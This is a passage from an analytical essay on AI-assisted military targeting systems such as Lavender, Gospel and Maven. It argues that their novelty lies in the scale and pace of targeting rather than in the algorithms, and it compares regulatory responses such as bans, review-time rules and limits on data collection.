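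Badalič (2021) reached a related conclusion about the American military. He argues that its criteria for selecting targets were so broad that it could not tell civilians from lawful targets, even after it added AI to recognise objects and analyse metadata.

If an army hired enough analysts to match Maven's output without AI, but kept the same number of people approving strikes, each approver would have as little time per target as with Maven, so the worry about hurried approval would remain.

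Some other worries are smaller with thousands of analysts, because they do not all share one model's flaws, and some may refuse to continue or talk to a journalist. They are also expensive, so a government would have to decide openly that it wanted this many targets. Schmitt mentions analysts' slowness almost in passing, but it used to limit how many people an army could consider killing.

AI can strengthen the conditions that weaken restraint in killing, but it did not introduce them, and people can still do terrible things quickly without it. Renic and Schwarz take three such conditions from the work of the psychologist Herbert Kelman: an authority approves the killing, routine leaves few moments at which anyone has to decide, and the killers stop seeing the victims as human. Renic and Schwarz find all three in the American drone programme, where people chose the targets and fired the missiles.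 President Obama said of the programme that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy".

An older homing missile that dives at the first warm engine it detects follows a rule that an engineer could print out. It seeks one type of object and flies for only a few minutes. If it were released over a city at rush hour, though, it would very probably hit a taxi or a bus. The law already forbids such an attack because nobody has directed it at a specific military target.

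This weapon contains no AI, yet it is less acceptable than most systems that do. Limiting what it can attack and how long it can operate does little good once there is no limit on where it can operate. So although machines have selected targets since the 1940s, they did so acceptably only where there were few civilians to hit or where people had already found the enemy.

The remaining difference is that Lavender singles a man out, whereas the missile kills the bus passengers by accident. Christof Heyns, a former UN expert on unlawful killings, argued that people whom an autonomous weapon attacks have no chance to appeal to an enemy's humanity. His objection may be a good one against much of modern warfare, but it doesn't separate the new systems from the old. A submarine's crew had no such chance with a torpedo behind them, and a man asleep at home has none when a human pilot bombs his house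 from several kilometres up.

### A change of scale and organisation

These cases favour a middle view, that the change lies in how armed forces organise targeting and how much of it they do, not in the algorithm. In its commentary on Iran, RUSI points out that military algorithms are decades old and says that what "appears to be novel is the scale and pace" of the operations. Renic and Schwarz call autonomous weapons "both a continuation of and departure from the past". Even +972 Magazine, which published the Lavender investigation, took up this view in *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, where experts in law and AI warfare attribute the carnage in Gaza to "concerted human decisions".

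In Blanchard and Bruun's example, Gospel, a human formally authorises each strike, but the process reportedly moves so quickly from recommendation to attack that little separates the two. At worst, they write, an army uses decision support as a "de facto" autonomous weapon.

Without the software, an army could not search two million people's records every day, but how dangerous this is depends largely on how the army uses the software. The same software would be much less dangerous in an army that started only from known suspects and spent an hour on each.

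Those who consider AI-assisted targeting a change of kind can reasonably reply that a big enough difference of degree is a difference of kind. Courts sometimes reason this way about surveillance. American police have long been free to follow a suspect's car, but in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court held that they generally need a warrant to obtain a long record of where a person's phone has been. Part of the reasoning was that following people for weeks used to be too expensive to do often, which protected their privacy even though no law required it.

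The slowness of analysts gave civilians similar protection. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, a team of 20 reviewers can do 960 in a 12-hour day. If the software proposes 5,000 targets in that time, more than 4,000 cannot be properly checked, and the safeguard fails however careful the reviewers are.

Sari (2026) argues that the legal duty to verify a target "attaches to the actual person or object selected for engagement". On this view, a system's average accuracy is not enough. The army could learn something about its software by checking a sample of Lavender's names, but it would not have verified anyone outside the sample.

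The reply succeeds, but it supports the middle view more than a break between old and new technology. By adding 100 reviewers, an army can check 5,760 targets a day instead of 960 without changing its software. An army would also cross the threshold without any AI if it gave two tired officers thousands of hand-picked targets to check.

### What each view implies for regulation

If AI-assisted targeting is continuous with accepted practice, states mainly need to apply existing law. Schmitt asks for well-trained users and for Israel to stay alert to abuse. Wood and colleagues want regulators to write rules for particular systems and tasks instead of for "AI". The neural-network Phalanx supports their view, since it and Lavender would need very different rules. Bode and Watts also see continuity, but they would put their conditions for human control in a treaty and have states disclose how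 they operate the weapons they already own. Navies would probably find those requirements harder to accept than a ban on weapons they haven't built.

A change of kind would justify new prohibitions. In *War criminality* (2022), the British organisation Article 36, which introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, calls for bans on autonomous weapons that people cannot meaningfully control and on those that target people directly rather than objects such as military vehicles.

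Those bans would miss the systems that raise the strongest worries about a change of kind, because the usual definitions of an autonomous weapon exclude decision support. Sowemimo (2026) notes this about the American definition. Opinio Juris' *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making* (2024) argues that the focus on autonomous weapons has overshadowed other military uses of AI. To cover Lavender, a ban would have to address the practice itself, for instance by forbidding strikes on people whom an army has identified only by a score. It would also have to cover scores based on hand-written rules, or an army could avoid the ban by using a points table.

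The middle view supports rules about staffing and procedure. A state could require a minimum review time for each planned target, limit how many nominations one officer may approve in a shift, and stop the software from proposing more once reviewers fall behind. These rules would apply to fast human analysts as well as to Maven. They would need an exception for defence against incoming fire, because a ship with 17 seconds to react cannot wait 15 minutes for a review. They would also be hard to enforce. Inspectors can examine a weapon, but they would need an army's own logs to learn how long its officers looked at a file, and few armies would open those to a rival.

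Population-wide searches also depend on data collected beforehand, often in peacetime and about people nobody suspected. Blanchard and Bruun note that the talks on autonomous weapons have largely left human rights law aside, and that a separate process on decision support could address surveillance and draw on the rules for AI in policing and health care. Limits on data collection would restrain a system like Lavender before any officer had a name to approve, and they would work equally well whether the system used a trained model or a points table.
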